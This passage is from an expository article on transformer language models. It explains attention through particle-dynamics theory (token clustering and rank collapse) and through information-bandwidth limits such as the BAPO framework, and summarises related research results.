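A shift of 768 numbers also has just a size and a direction, so the contrast with forces is less sharp than it looks. But a direction in 768 dimensions can encode a lot of information, and training has tuned the later layers to respond to particular directions. For example, attention at "Bridge" might copy information from either "Golden Gate" or "Brooklyn". The two shifts could have the same length but different directions, and so lead the model to predict different cities.

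Physical systems can store information too. A seismograph's trace records the forces that moved the pen, and a geologist can use it to locate an earthquake. A free-body diagram of the pen would correctly describe its motion, but it wouldn't explain how to read the trace. Similarly, the length of an arrow in a Transformer's diagram is a poor guide to its importance. The effect of a shift depends on how strongly later layers respond to its direction, so a small shift can decide the prediction while a large one has little effect.

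### Isolated is not the same as independent

The five differences so far concern the kind of force. A more basic problem, which arises even in ordinary mechanics, is that drawing a body alone doesn't make it independent of the others.

OpenStax gives an example with two blocks. One rests on a table, and a string connects it over a pulley to a second block that hangs in the air. The diagram of the block on the table shows its weight, the upward push of the table and the tension $T$ in the string, with no sign of the hanging block. But the diagram doesn't give the value of $T$. To find it, a student usually has to solve the equations for both blocks together. Without friction, the answer is

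$$T = \frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\, g$$

where $m_1$ is the mass on the table, $m_2$ is the hanging mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With 3 kilograms on the table and 1 hanging, the tension is about 7.4 newtons. If the hanging mass doubles, the tension rises to about 11.8 newtons. The same free-body diagram describes both cases, with a different value for $T$.

A Transformer has the same dependence, repeated in every layer. With $\ell$ for the number of the layer, the update at position $i$ is

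$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = g_\ell\!\left(x_i^{(\ell)} + s_i^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad s_i^{(\ell)} = S_\ell\!\left(x_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, x_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $g_\ell$ adds the output of the layer's feed-forward network, as in the earlier formula, and $S_\ell$ is the whole attention step. The first equation is the free-body diagram. The second gives the force, which depends on the current vector of every token up to position $i$. Attention in earlier layers has already changed those vectors.

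An example with two layers and three tokens shows the consequence. Token 1 starts with the number 8, and tokens 2 and 3 start with 0. Each layer has one head that copies numbers unchanged, and the example leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward networks.

In layer 1, token 2 gives half of its attention to token 1 and half to itself, so it ends the layer with 4. Token 3 attends only to itself and stays at 0. In layer 2, token 3 divides its attention between token 2 and itself, with none going to token 1. Suppose its score for itself is 0, and its score for token 2 is $\ln 3$ when token 2 holds 4 and 0 when token 2 holds 0. Since token 2 holds 4, it gets a weight of 3/4, and token 3 ends with $\tfrac34 \times 4 = 3$.

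| | Token 1 starts at 8 | Token 1 starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 2 after layer 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Attention from token 3 to token 1, both layers | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from token 3 to token 2, layer 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Token 3 after layer 2 | 3 | 0 |

Token 3 never attends to token 1, but its final value depends entirely on token 1's starting value. Token 3's diagram for layer 2 has only one arrow from another token, token 2. That arrow is correct, but calculating its length requires going back to token 1.

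Token 1 affects this arrow in two ways. It changes what token 2 has to offer, and it changes how much attention token 2 receives. If the weight had stayed at 1/2, token 3 would have ended with 2, so the change in attention accounts for the remaining 1. (Methods that hold attention weights fixed capture only the first effect.)

Chang gives a general form of this calculation. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ stand for what the two layers add, the result of both is

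$$(1 + V_2)(1 + V_1)\,x = x + V_1 x + V_2 x + V_2 V_1 x$$

The last term contains the effects that pass through both layers, such as token 1's effect on token 3. The formula is only schematic, because what a layer adds depends on the vectors it receives and isn't given by a fixed matrix.

The number of possible routes grows quickly with depth. *InterCMDM* (2026), which applies masked attention to generating human movement, treats the mask as a network of one-way links and notes that a model with $L$ layers can pass information along paths of up to $L$ links. In each of GPT-2's 12 layers, information from "The" can stay at its current position or move to a later one. It can therefore reach "fox" by 364 routes, not counting the choice of heads, and only 12 of these are direct.

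*Self-attention is a Dyson equation for many-body machine learning* (2026) comes close to reversing the single-token view, since on its account attention is useful because it goes beyond a one-body description. For models of physical systems, the paper compares attention with a simpler method that adds up a separate term for each particle, which amounts to describing each particle in an average field. It maps attention onto a quantity from quantum physics that follows two particles jointly, and argues that a model needs attention to predict properties that depend on such joint behaviour.

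The free-body method is still valid as bookkeeping. Engineers use it for bridges, where the load on each beam depends on the others. In one respect the Transformer is easier to handle than the two blocks, because each layer reads only vectors that the previous layer has finished, so there are no simultaneous equations to solve. But the method still needs the forces as inputs, and when GPT-2 generates text, they come from the KV cache. After 1,000 tokens, the cache holds about 18 million numbers, compared with 768 in the new token's vector.

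## Theory of tokens as interacting particles

A free-body diagram takes the forces as given. To calculate them as well, one has to follow all the tokens together, as an astronomer follows all the stars in a cluster. Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, took this approach four years before Lu and Guo's paper (the two Lus are different people). They start from a general equation for $n$ moving particles:

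$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F(x_i;\, x_1, \dots, x_n,\, t) + G(x_i, t)$$

$F$ is the part of particle $i$'s velocity that comes from the other particles. $G$ is the part it would have without them, for example from a current in the surrounding liquid. The equation gives the velocity directly, like the equation of motion for a bead in thick liquid.

Equations like this rarely have an exact solution, so a computer moves the particles forward in short steps of length $\gamma$. A simple method handles the two parts in turn:

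$$\tilde x_i = x_i + \gamma F(x_i;\, x_1, \dots, x_n,\, t), \qquad x_i' = \tilde x_i + \gamma G(\tilde x_i, t)$$

These are the two lines of a Transformer layer, with attention as $\gamma F$, the feed-forward network as $\gamma G$ and depth as time.

Taking the two parts in turn causes an error of order $\gamma^2$ in each step. Applying half of $G$ before $F$ and half after it reduces the error to order $\gamma^3$. Lu and colleagues used this pattern to build the Macaron Net, whose layers have a feed-forward network on each side of attention. It did better than a standard Transformer with the same number of parameters on every task they tried. This result only weakly supports the physical picture, because the new order of steps could help for other reasons. The error estimates also assume short steps, but training doesn't force layers to make small changes.

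### Tokens on a sphere

Lu and colleagues left $F$ and $G$ open. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, chose an interaction simple enough for proofs:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\!\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}\, x_j\right), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}$$

Each $x_i$ is a vector of length 1, so the tokens are points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. This simplifies normalisation by leaving out the learned scale for each entry. In ALBERT, a trained encoder that uses the same weights in every layer, Geshkovski and colleagues found that this scale was nearly uniform, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008.

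The dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. $\beta$ controls how sharply attention favours similar tokens. At $\beta = 0$ every token gets the same weight, and at large $\beta$ each token attends almost only to itself and its closest neighbours. $Z_i$ is the softmax denominator. $P_i$ removes the part of the pull that points along $x_i$ itself, so the token stays on the surface as it moves. Time $t$ stands for depth.

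All the learned matrices are the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Lu and Guo compare this case to gravity. The model has a single head, the same weights in every layer, and no causal mask or feed-forward network.

### Why the tokens draw together

Two tokens are enough to show the mechanism. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. For $\beta = 0$ the equation reduces to

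$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = 1 - \rho^2$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the tokens coincide or are exactly opposite each other, so the angle keeps shrinking. Tokens that start 90 degrees apart are about 40 degrees apart at $t = 1$, 15 at $t = 2$ and 6 at $t = 3$. Each token moves towards an average that includes the other, and nothing in the model pushes them apart.

Any number of tokens will also converge to a single point in three or more dimensions, for every $\beta \ge 0$ and almost every starting arrangement. "Almost every" means that a random start has zero probability of being an exception. Rigollet traces the theorem to earlier work on synchronisation, the process by which coupled oscillators fall into step. *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle* (2025) gave the separate proof needed for the circle.

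The proof uses a quantity that the motion never decreases:

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta} \sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$$

$E$ is largest when all tokens coincide. Since $E$ can't keep rising forever, the tokens must settle into an arrangement where the pulls no longer move them. Several such arrangements exist, including two tokens at opposite poles, but all except the single cluster are unstable because some small displacement raises $E$. Tokens that start at random positions have zero probability of settling into an unstable arrangement.

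A model whose token vectors all reached the single cluster would be useless for language. Given "The quick brown fox", it would have identical vectors at all four positions, so the unembedding matrix would give the same next-word probabilities at each. The model couldn't predict "quick" after "The" but "brown" after "quick".

### How long the collapse takes

The theorem describes infinite depth, and the approach can be extremely slow. With two tokens and a general $\beta$,

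$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2 e^{\beta\rho}\,(1 - \rho^2)}{e^{\beta} + e^{\beta\rho}}$$

At 90 degrees, the rate is 1 for $\beta = 0$ but only about 0.00025 for $\beta = 9$, because at $\beta = 9$ each token gives more than 99.9 per cent of its attention to itself.

When there are many tokens and $\beta$ is large, nearby tokens quickly form groups, which then merge very slowly. In simulations on a circle by Geshkovski and colleagues, the tokens stayed for a while in two groups at $\beta = 4$ and three at $\beta = 9$. These counts agree with the estimate of roughly $\sqrt{\beta}$ groups in *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle*. According to Rigollet, well-separated groups tighten within a time proportional to $\beta$ and can then last for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. For very large $\beta$, the closest pair merges first while the others hardly move. A network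 of limited depth could therefore end while several groups remain. Rigollet considers this desirable because separate groups preserve differences between tokens.

Normalisation also affects how fast the tokens align. In a version where all pairs of tokens are at the same angle, $1 - \rho$ shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ if the model normalises after each attention step, as the 2017 Transformer did. If it normalises before the step, as GPT-2 and most newer models do, $1 - \rho$ shrinks only like $1/t^2$, because the pulls make the vectors in the residual stream longer and so harder to turn. At $t = 10$, these expressions equal about two billionths and one hundredth, respectively.

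Long texts speed up the collapse. If $\beta$ stays fixed as the number of tokens $n$ grows, the attention weights flatten towards $1/n$ and each token moves towards nearly the same average. Suppose instead that $\beta = \gamma \log n$ (here $\gamma$ is a constant, not a step length) and that all pairs have cosine $\rho$. In the softmax total, a token's own term is then $n^{\gamma}$ and the others add up to about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. These are equal in order of magnitude at

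$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Below this value, each token attends mainly to the others, and the outputs of a single attention step, before the model adds them to the residual stream, approach the same direction as $n$ grows. Above it, each token attends mainly to itself, and the angles between tokens don't change. For $\rho = 0.5$, the boundary is $\gamma = 2$, and the cosine between outputs approaches 1 below it, 0.8 at it and 0.5 above it. Rigollet notes that several long-context models, including Qwen, scale their attention scores with $\log n$.

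### How much depends on the value matrix

Geshkovski and colleagues relax some of the assumptions by proving that if all the tokens start in the same half of the sphere, they gather exponentially fast for any $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The token furthest from the centre of that half can only move inwards, because every token it attends to lies at least as far in. Random starting points satisfy this condition with probability 1 when there are no more tokens than dimensions, which for 768-dimensional vectors means texts of up to 768 tokens.

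This proof still requires the value matrix to be the identity, so that attention copies each token's vector without transforming it first. If the value matrix is minus the identity, tokens repel each other and $E$ falls. Trained value matrices are neither, and Geshkovski and colleagues leave a general proof as an open problem. Among later work, *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025) studies the temporary groups without requiring every matrix to be a multiple of the identity.

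*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) calls the earlier assumptions unrealistic and derives conditions on the weights. The paper drops normalisation, so vectors can change length, and combines the query, key and value matrices into one matrix $A$. If $A$ is symmetric and positive definite (it never turns a vector by 90 degrees or more), the distance between any two tokens, measured with $A$, can't shrink. If $A$ is negative definite, the distance can't grow, and under a further condition all tokens shrink to zero.

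Two tokens can move apart while their directions become more alike, so growing distances don't contradict the clustering theorem. For example, if two tokens move from $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(10, 2)$ and $(10, -2)$, the distance between them grows from 2 to 4, but the angle shrinks from 90 degrees to about 23. Pham and colleagues saw this pattern in a 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia text with constraints on its weights. Without normalisation and feed-forward networks, the vectors grew and formed a few groups that moved in similar directions. Groups with similar directions also appeared in the later layers of the complete model. The vectors also grew in GPT-2 with the same parts removed.

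Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clusters in the complete ALBERT model. On one paragraph from Wikipedia, the cosines between token vectors moved towards 1 through the 24 layers, and moved closer to 1 when they extended the model to 48 layers. This fits the theory, but they tested only one paragraph, and ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which makes it the kind of Transformer the theory describes best.

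### Attention without the residual stream

In all these models, each step adds a small change to the existing vector. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied what happens when each attention step replaces the vectors instead. To do this, they removed the skip connections, which carry the old vector around each step and so make the residual stream possible. They also removed the feed-forward networks.

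Put the vectors into a table with one row per position, and let $r$ measure how far the table is from one whose rows are all equal. Dong and colleagues prove that after one layer

$$r' \le c\, r^3$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the learned matrices and the number of heads. With $c = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the limit falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. Repeated averaging alone would remove roughly a fixed fraction of the differences at each step. Here the process accelerates because similar tokens also have similar queries and therefore similar attention weights. Differences between the weights are of order $r^2$, and the model multiplies them by differences between the tokens, of order $r$.

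The inequality guarantees collapse only if $c r^2$ is below 1, but the experiments showed collapse more widely. Dong and colleagues ran 32 samples of 128 tokens through three trained encoders, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. When they removed the skip connections, the vectors rapidly became alike in all three. The feed-forward networks didn't seem to slow the collapse, although in theory they can do so by stretching small differences. Dong and colleagues point out that this is not a fair test of these networks, because removing the skip connections gives them inputs very unlike those in training.

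Skip connections can prevent the collapse, but they don't always do so. The proof uses cases such as a model whose value matrices are all zero, so attention adds nothing and every token keeps its original vector. This is consistent with the result of Geshkovski and colleagues, in whose model tokens gather despite skip connections because identity value matrices pull them together at every step.

Dong and colleagues also split the output of small trained models into routes that either pass through one head or skip the layer at each step. Routes through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorising labels, above 0.6 on sorting letters and above 0.65 on finding the outer points of a set. Long routes did little better than guessing. GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, such routes, and only 144 of them pass through a single head. The accuracy results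 suggest that long routes may matter much less than their number implies. But the models tested had only six layers and two or three heads per layer, so the evidence doesn't settle the question for language models.

### The feed-forward network as an outside field

Geshkovski and colleagues left out the feed-forward network because their methods couldn't handle it. In the particle picture, this network acts as an external field on the sphere. The field can vary with position and layer, but within a layer it pushes any token at a given position the same way, wherever the other tokens are.

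Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, add such a field to the energy. To keep the mathematics manageable, they fix the weights, drop the softmax total, and tie the network's two matrices together so that the field comes from a landscape of hills and valleys. Dropping the softmax total restores the superposition that the softmax breaks. With attraction between tokens, the energy is still highest when all tokens sit at one point, and the landscape determines which point that is.

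Repulsive attention alone would spread a very large number of tokens evenly over the sphere. Álvarez-López and colleagues show that adding a feed-forward network typically makes such an even spread impossible. For most choices of weights, the tokens can come to rest only in separate clusters. They also prove that, on a circle and for large $\beta$, no tight cluster in a stable arrangement can contain more than about 57 per cent of the tokens, so repulsion still prevents a complete collapse.

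*Random Quadratic Form on a Sphere* (Engel and Shalova, 2026) describes a model in which tokens gather without attention. The model replaces the feed-forward network with a random linear one that keeps changing with depth and is the same for every token. Each token on its own wanders over the sphere with no preferred direction, but any two end up either together or at exactly opposite points, because the same random updates act on both. No information passes between tokens in this model, so similar vectors aren't proof of mixing. The cosine similarities that Geshkovski and colleagues measured in ALBERT could come partly from the feed-forward networks, which all positions share.

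### When the field is stronger than attention

In *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026) ask how strong the field must be to determine where the tokens go. They allow any query, key and value matrices and compare the field's strength with the norm of the value matrix, $\lVert V \rVert$, the largest factor by which $V$ can lengthen a vector. All tokens have length 1 and the attention weights sum to 1, so the pull of attention on a token is at most $\lVert V \rVert$.

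Choose any target point on the sphere and a field of strength $k$ that points towards it from everywhere. If $\theta$ is the angle between a token and the target, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \le -(k - \lVert V \rVert)$$

When $k$ is larger than $\lVert V \rVert$, every token approaches the target even if attention pulls directly against the field. With $\lVert V \rVert = 1$ and $k = 1.5$, the angle falls by at least 0.5 radians per unit of time, so even a token on the far side arrives within about 6.3 units. The field fades out very close to the target, so the theorem guarantees only that the tokens end up in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of it. The exceptions are starting positions with a token exactly opposite the target, where the field has no direction to push. A feed-forward network with one hidden unit can produce this field, although Maranzatto and colleagues designed a special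 activation function for it.

A weaker field can fail to hold the tokens at the target. Suppose $V$ rotates every vector by 90 degrees without changing its length, so that $\lVert V \rVert = 1$. If all tokens were at the target, attention would push each of them sideways with strength 1. No field whose strength stays below 1 everywhere can cancel that push, so the tokens can't stay there, whatever the query and key matrices are. In simulations with 100 tokens in 10 dimensions, the change came at $k = 1$, as predicted.

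Other value matrices are easier to overcome. In simulations with random matrices, the tokens gathered even below the threshold, but not at the target. As the field grew stronger, the point where they gathered moved towards the target. Neither part of the theorem covers fields that are stronger than $\lVert V \rVert$ in some places and weaker in others.

Above the threshold, each token ends up near the target whatever the other tokens do, which is an extreme form of the free-body picture. But a field with a single target also erases the differences between tokens, so a strong feed-forward network doesn't by itself prevent collapse. Maranzatto and colleagues outline a version with several targets, in which tokens from different regions go to different places.

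They then compared the two strengths in each layer of three trained language models. For the feed-forward network, they searched for the strongest push it gives any unit vector, starting from many random points. For attention, they summed the norms of $W_O W_V$ over all heads, with and without a correction for normalisation.

| Model | Layers | Strongest feed-forward push compared with the attention limit |
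|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | 12 | Similar in size, and larger in several early layers |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | Larger in a small group of middle layers, with another rise near the end |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 22 | Small in much of the network, and close to the limit in the last layer |

These results don't show that the feed-forward network controls the tokens in the layers where its number is larger. The theorem requires a strong field almost everywhere, but the comparison uses the field's maximum, which may occur only in small regions, as further experiments by Maranzatto and colleagues suggest. Real token vectors might rarely enter those regions. The attention number is also an extreme, because it assumes that every head pushes as hard as it can in the same direction. On ordinary text, either push could be far below its maximum, so the comparison doesn't establish which is usually larger.

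### From idealised models to trained ones

The particle models are most useful for explaining how each part of a Transformer affects the differences between tokens. Averaging reduces these differences, skip connections slow the reduction, and normalising before attention slows it further. Such results can guide design. Álvarez-López and colleagues mention that the developers of OLMo 2, a family of language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, used scaling rules from related theory in training.

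The theory is much less informative about how much a trained model mixes tokens, because it tracks how similar the vectors are, not what they contain. A GPT-2 head that copies each token's identity to the next position moves a lot of information without making the vectors alike, provided it writes the copy into a separate part of the residual stream. Tokens can also become alike without exchanging anything, as they do in Engel and Shalova's model.

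A unit of time in the theory also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of layers. How far one layer of GPT-2 moves a token depends on the size of the attention shift relative to the token's vector, and training determines both sizes.

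## Theory of how much information attention can carry

A model's design limits how much information attention can move between positions, and training determines how much it moves in practice. Suppose each layer has 32 attention heads that output 128 numbers each. Attention can then write 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers into a position in one layer. If the residual stream is also 4,096 numbers wide, that is enough to rewrite the position's whole vector. The same is true of GPT-2, which has 12 heads of 64 numbers each and a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

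At 16 bits each, 4,096 numbers hold 65,536 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so one attention step could in principle carry the identities of more than 3,800 tokens.

### Why the count is only a ceiling

A head averages the values it reads, which destroys information. If it gives equal attention to two positions with values 3 and 5, it outputs 4, the same as it would for 1 and 7. Precision also limits how much a head can carry, because a 16-bit number conveys 16 bits of information only if later layers respond to its last binary digit, which rounding errors easily corrupt.

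Many newer models also let several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory in the KV cache. If 32 heads share 8 sets, each earlier position provides 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per layer instead of 4,096. Each head still has its own attention weights, so a position can collect 4,096 different numbers, but only by reading from several positions.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count the links in Llama 3 70B, which has 8 sets of keys and values in each of 80 layers. The prediction at token 101 can draw on 100 earlier positions, which makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links with 128 numbers each. Far fewer than these 8.2 million numbers reach token 101, because each head reduces all 100 positions to one average.

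Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, derive a limit for one attention layer with $H$ heads, $d_h$ numbers per head and a text of $L$ tokens. If the value vectors at different positions are nearly uncorrelated, the number of bits that a position can read grows at most in proportion to

$$H \cdot \log_2 L \cdot \sqrt{d_h}$$

With estimated sizes for GPT-4o, the formula gives about 18,425 bits, though this figure is rough because the formula leaves a constant unspecified. That is still far more than the 44 bits needed to store the order of 16 items, yet GPT-4o's accuracy on permutation puzzles fell from 78 per cent at 10 moves to 34 per cent at 30.

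Guo and colleagues conclude that total capacity doesn't limit the model on these puzzles. They suggest instead that attention spreads out as the reasoning gets longer. But they estimate that the spreading they measured would explain only about 11 per cent of the rise in errors per step.

### Two routes through the model

Information can move up through the layers at one position, in the residual stream, or across from an earlier position to a later one, through attention. Beckmann and Butlin call these routes "information highways". Neither leads downwards, which is the drawback that Beckmann and Queloz pointed out. At position $t$ and layer $\ell$, the model can read only these earlier results:

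$$\{(t', \ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

For example, when GPT-2 processes "jumps" after "The quick brown fox", "fox" has already passed through all 12 layers. But layer 1 can read only the keys and values it computed from the embedding of "fox", because the cache doesn't store the final output.

Parallel training requires this restriction because no finished vectors exist yet when layer 1 runs. During generation they do exist, so the restriction has no benefit.

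Only the chosen token returns to the bottom of the model. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put the capacity of this channel at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. They also cite an experiment on two-step questions in which a model computed the first answer in too late a layer for the remaining layers to compute the second. Copying that answer back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 per cent of these failures.

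### Returning the finished vector to the first layer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, open a wider route back down. Let $h_{t-1}$ be the final-layer vector at the previous position and $e_t$ the embedding of the new token. The input to the first layer is then

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

where $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The new token's embedding thus controls how much of each entry passes through. The two extra multiplications add less than 1 per cent to the work per token.

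Training is harder because each input now depends on the finished vector at the previous position. Wang and colleagues approximate this dependence by running a training text through the model more than once. After an ordinary first pass, they shift every finished vector one position to the right and combine it with the embedding there before running the next pass, so that all positions can run in parallel. In one schedule, 75 per cent of the batches had one pass, 22 per cent had two and 3 per cent had three. Without the three-pass batches, the model became unstable when the feedback ran for more steps than in training.

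The table compares instruction-tuned models with 1 billion parameters by the percentage of problems they solve. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion, feedback on | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
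| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.9 |

The results in the two middle columns come from the same weights, so the difference between them, which is clear only on GSM8K, comes from the feedback during generation. Running the prompt through a second pass before generation helped on more benchmarks and raised the MATH-500 score to 48.4. Training the full-bandwidth model took about 28 per cent more computation than training the standard model on the same number of tokens. Wang and colleagues didn't test larger models, and warn that the feedback makes a model harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

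Tirosh and colleagues instead feed back the model's probabilities for the 1,024 most likely next tokens. During training, a second, already trained model supplies these probabilities in advance, so all positions can still run in parallel.

One test of the method uses a task that requires very little memory. The model reads an arrangement of five objects and a series of rearrangements, and has to give the final order. There are only 120 possible orders, so keeping track takes less than 7 bits. A two-layer Transformer with eight times as much training as the feedback model still handled at most 6 rearrangements and did no better than chance from 12 onwards. The feedback model solved all series of up to 12, even though its training signal came from that Transformer. With a better signal, it got 96 per cent right at 32 rearrangements, twice the length of the longest series in its training.

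The standard model's problem here is that it has to finish a growing series of steps in two layers, not that it has to carry too much information. The chosen tokens can't help because the task fixes the whole input in advance.

### What one attention layer can't look up

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds a different part of it. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) use it to prove, from a count of how much information attention can carry, that a single attention layer must fail at certain tasks. In their example, a prompt lists the mothers of $n$ people and then the professions of $n$ people, and asks for the profession of John's mother.

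Imagine Grace holds the list of mothers, Faye holds the list of professions and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other, just as a position in a single layer reads both lists at the same moment. Grace can send "Helen". Faye doesn't know which name matters, so her message has to give everyone's profession. With $n$ people and $n$ possible professions, that takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. With fewer bits, two different lists would produce the same message, and Xavier couldn't tell them apart.

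A head divides a weighted sum of values by a sum of weights. Faye's list adds $d$ numbers to the first sum, where $d$ is the length of a value vector, and one number to the second. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, the layer must therefore fail on some prompts if

$$H(d+1)\,p < n \log_2 n$$

For 32 heads, 128 numbers and 16 bits, the left side is 66,048, so the limit is about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the layer would get at least 17 per cent of all possible questions wrong.

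A second layer avoids the problem. The first layer copies "Helen" to the position of the question, and the second uses the name to look up one profession, which takes about a dozen bits. The count of 65,536 bits is therefore a poor guide to which tasks a model can do, because a specific query can make a very large message unnecessary.

### The bounded attention prefix oracle

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, suspect that trained models can reliably pass on much less than their design allows. To study which tasks this would affect, they define the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Cut a text of $n$ tokens after token $k$ into a prefix and a suffix. A BAPO has to find the answer from the suffix and two limited sources of information about the prefix:

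- a summary of $a$ bits, computed without any knowledge of the suffix
- up to $b$ tokens of the prefix, selected by a rule that knows the suffix but judges each prefix token separately

The number $a$ is the prefix bandwidth and $b$ is the attention bandwidth. The summary stands for what earlier positions have worked out under the causal mask, and the selected tokens stand for what later positions look up. In symbols, a BAPO solves a task if

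$$h\big(f(x_1 \dots x_k),\ G,\ x_{k+1} \dots x_n,\ k\big) = \text{the correct answer}$$

for every possible cut. Here $f$ produces the summary, $G$ is the set of selected tokens with their positions, and $h$ can perform any computation. If the rule selects more than $b$ tokens, the method has to work with any $b$ of them. A task is BAPO-easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

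Checking whether two strings are equal is easy. Take 0110 followed by 0100, and cut after the sixth digit, which leaves 00 as the suffix. A one-bit summary records that the "01" before the cut matches the start of the first string. If the strings are equal, the first one must also end in 00. The rule selects a digit that contradicts this, here the 1 in third place. One contradiction shows that the strings differ, so $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ are enough for strings of any length.

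No fixed bandwidth is enough to decide whether strings of every length have more ones than zeros. If a 200-digit string is cut in the middle, the first half can contain anywhere from 0 to 100 ones, but a 6-bit summary of it has only 64 possible values, so at least two counts must share a value. If those counts are 40 and 45, and the second half has 56 ones, the total is either 96 or 101, and only 101 is a majority. The summary is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The selected digits don't help either, because the full proof constructs the two cases so that those digits also match. A larger summary fails in the same way on a long enough string, because longer strings have more possible counts.

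The majority task still needs very little information. A 10-bit summary is enough for 1,000 digits, and a single attention head could in principle solve the task. If it gives every digit equal attention, with a value of +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0, its output is positive exactly when 1s outnumber 0s. BAPO excludes this solution because its attention delivers separate tokens, not averages. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge that earlier theory treats the task as trivial for a Transformer. BAPO-hardness is therefore a hypothesis about what trained models do reliably, which needs experimental evidence.

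BAPO can also underestimate how hard a task is for a Transformer. Keeping track of five objects is BAPO-easy because it takes a 7-bit summary, yet the two-layer Transformers of Tirosh and colleagues failed at it. The definition doesn't limit the computation behind the summary, so a BAPO-easy task can still need more layers than a model has.

### Tests with and without written reasoning

Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that answered without reasoning first. Most did consistently well on the easy tasks, but no model beat random guessing on the hard ones at length 200. The pattern also appeared in more realistic material, where the models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. Schnabel and colleagues note that the cause of the limit is unknown.

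A model can solve more problems when it writes a chain of thought, the text it produces on the way to an answer. Each written token re-enters at the bottom of the model, so a long chain uses the narrow downward channel many times. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with a chain of thought, a BAPO with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ can solve any problem that a computer can solve, although the chain may be impractically long.

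Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that, for a BAPO with fixed bandwidth, the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the input on three tasks: majority, finding two numbers in a list that add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path between two points. Other hard tasks need shorter chains. For example, following $k$ pointers through a long list takes only $k$ written tokens.

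The work also exposed a loophole in the original definition. If the chain of thought first copies out the whole input, every cut leaves a complete copy on one side, and that side can solve the problem alone because its computation is unlimited. Tomlinson and colleagues close the loophole by requiring that a BAPO with the same limits could also compute the summary. Their lower bounds hold under both definitions.

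They then gave GPT-5.2 inputs of sizes 5 to 101. Its accuracy on the three tasks soon fell to chance without reasoning but was nearly perfect with it, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the majority and number tasks at size 101, and still got about a quarter of the larger majority problems wrong.

Any method that goes through a list item by item would show proportional growth, so this result alone doesn't identify bandwidth as the cause. The comparison with easy tasks is more informative. A model could also check whether two strings are equal by comparing them digit by digit, but the models answered almost perfectly without reasoning on that task, and when they did reason, they didn't use more tokens on longer strings.

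### Positions as machines in a parallel computer

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) compare what the transformer architecture allows with massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of large computer clusters. In this model, an input much too big for any one machine is split among many. In each round, a machine can perform any computation on its own memory and then exchange messages with the others. The messages it sends or receives in a round can't exceed the size of its memory.

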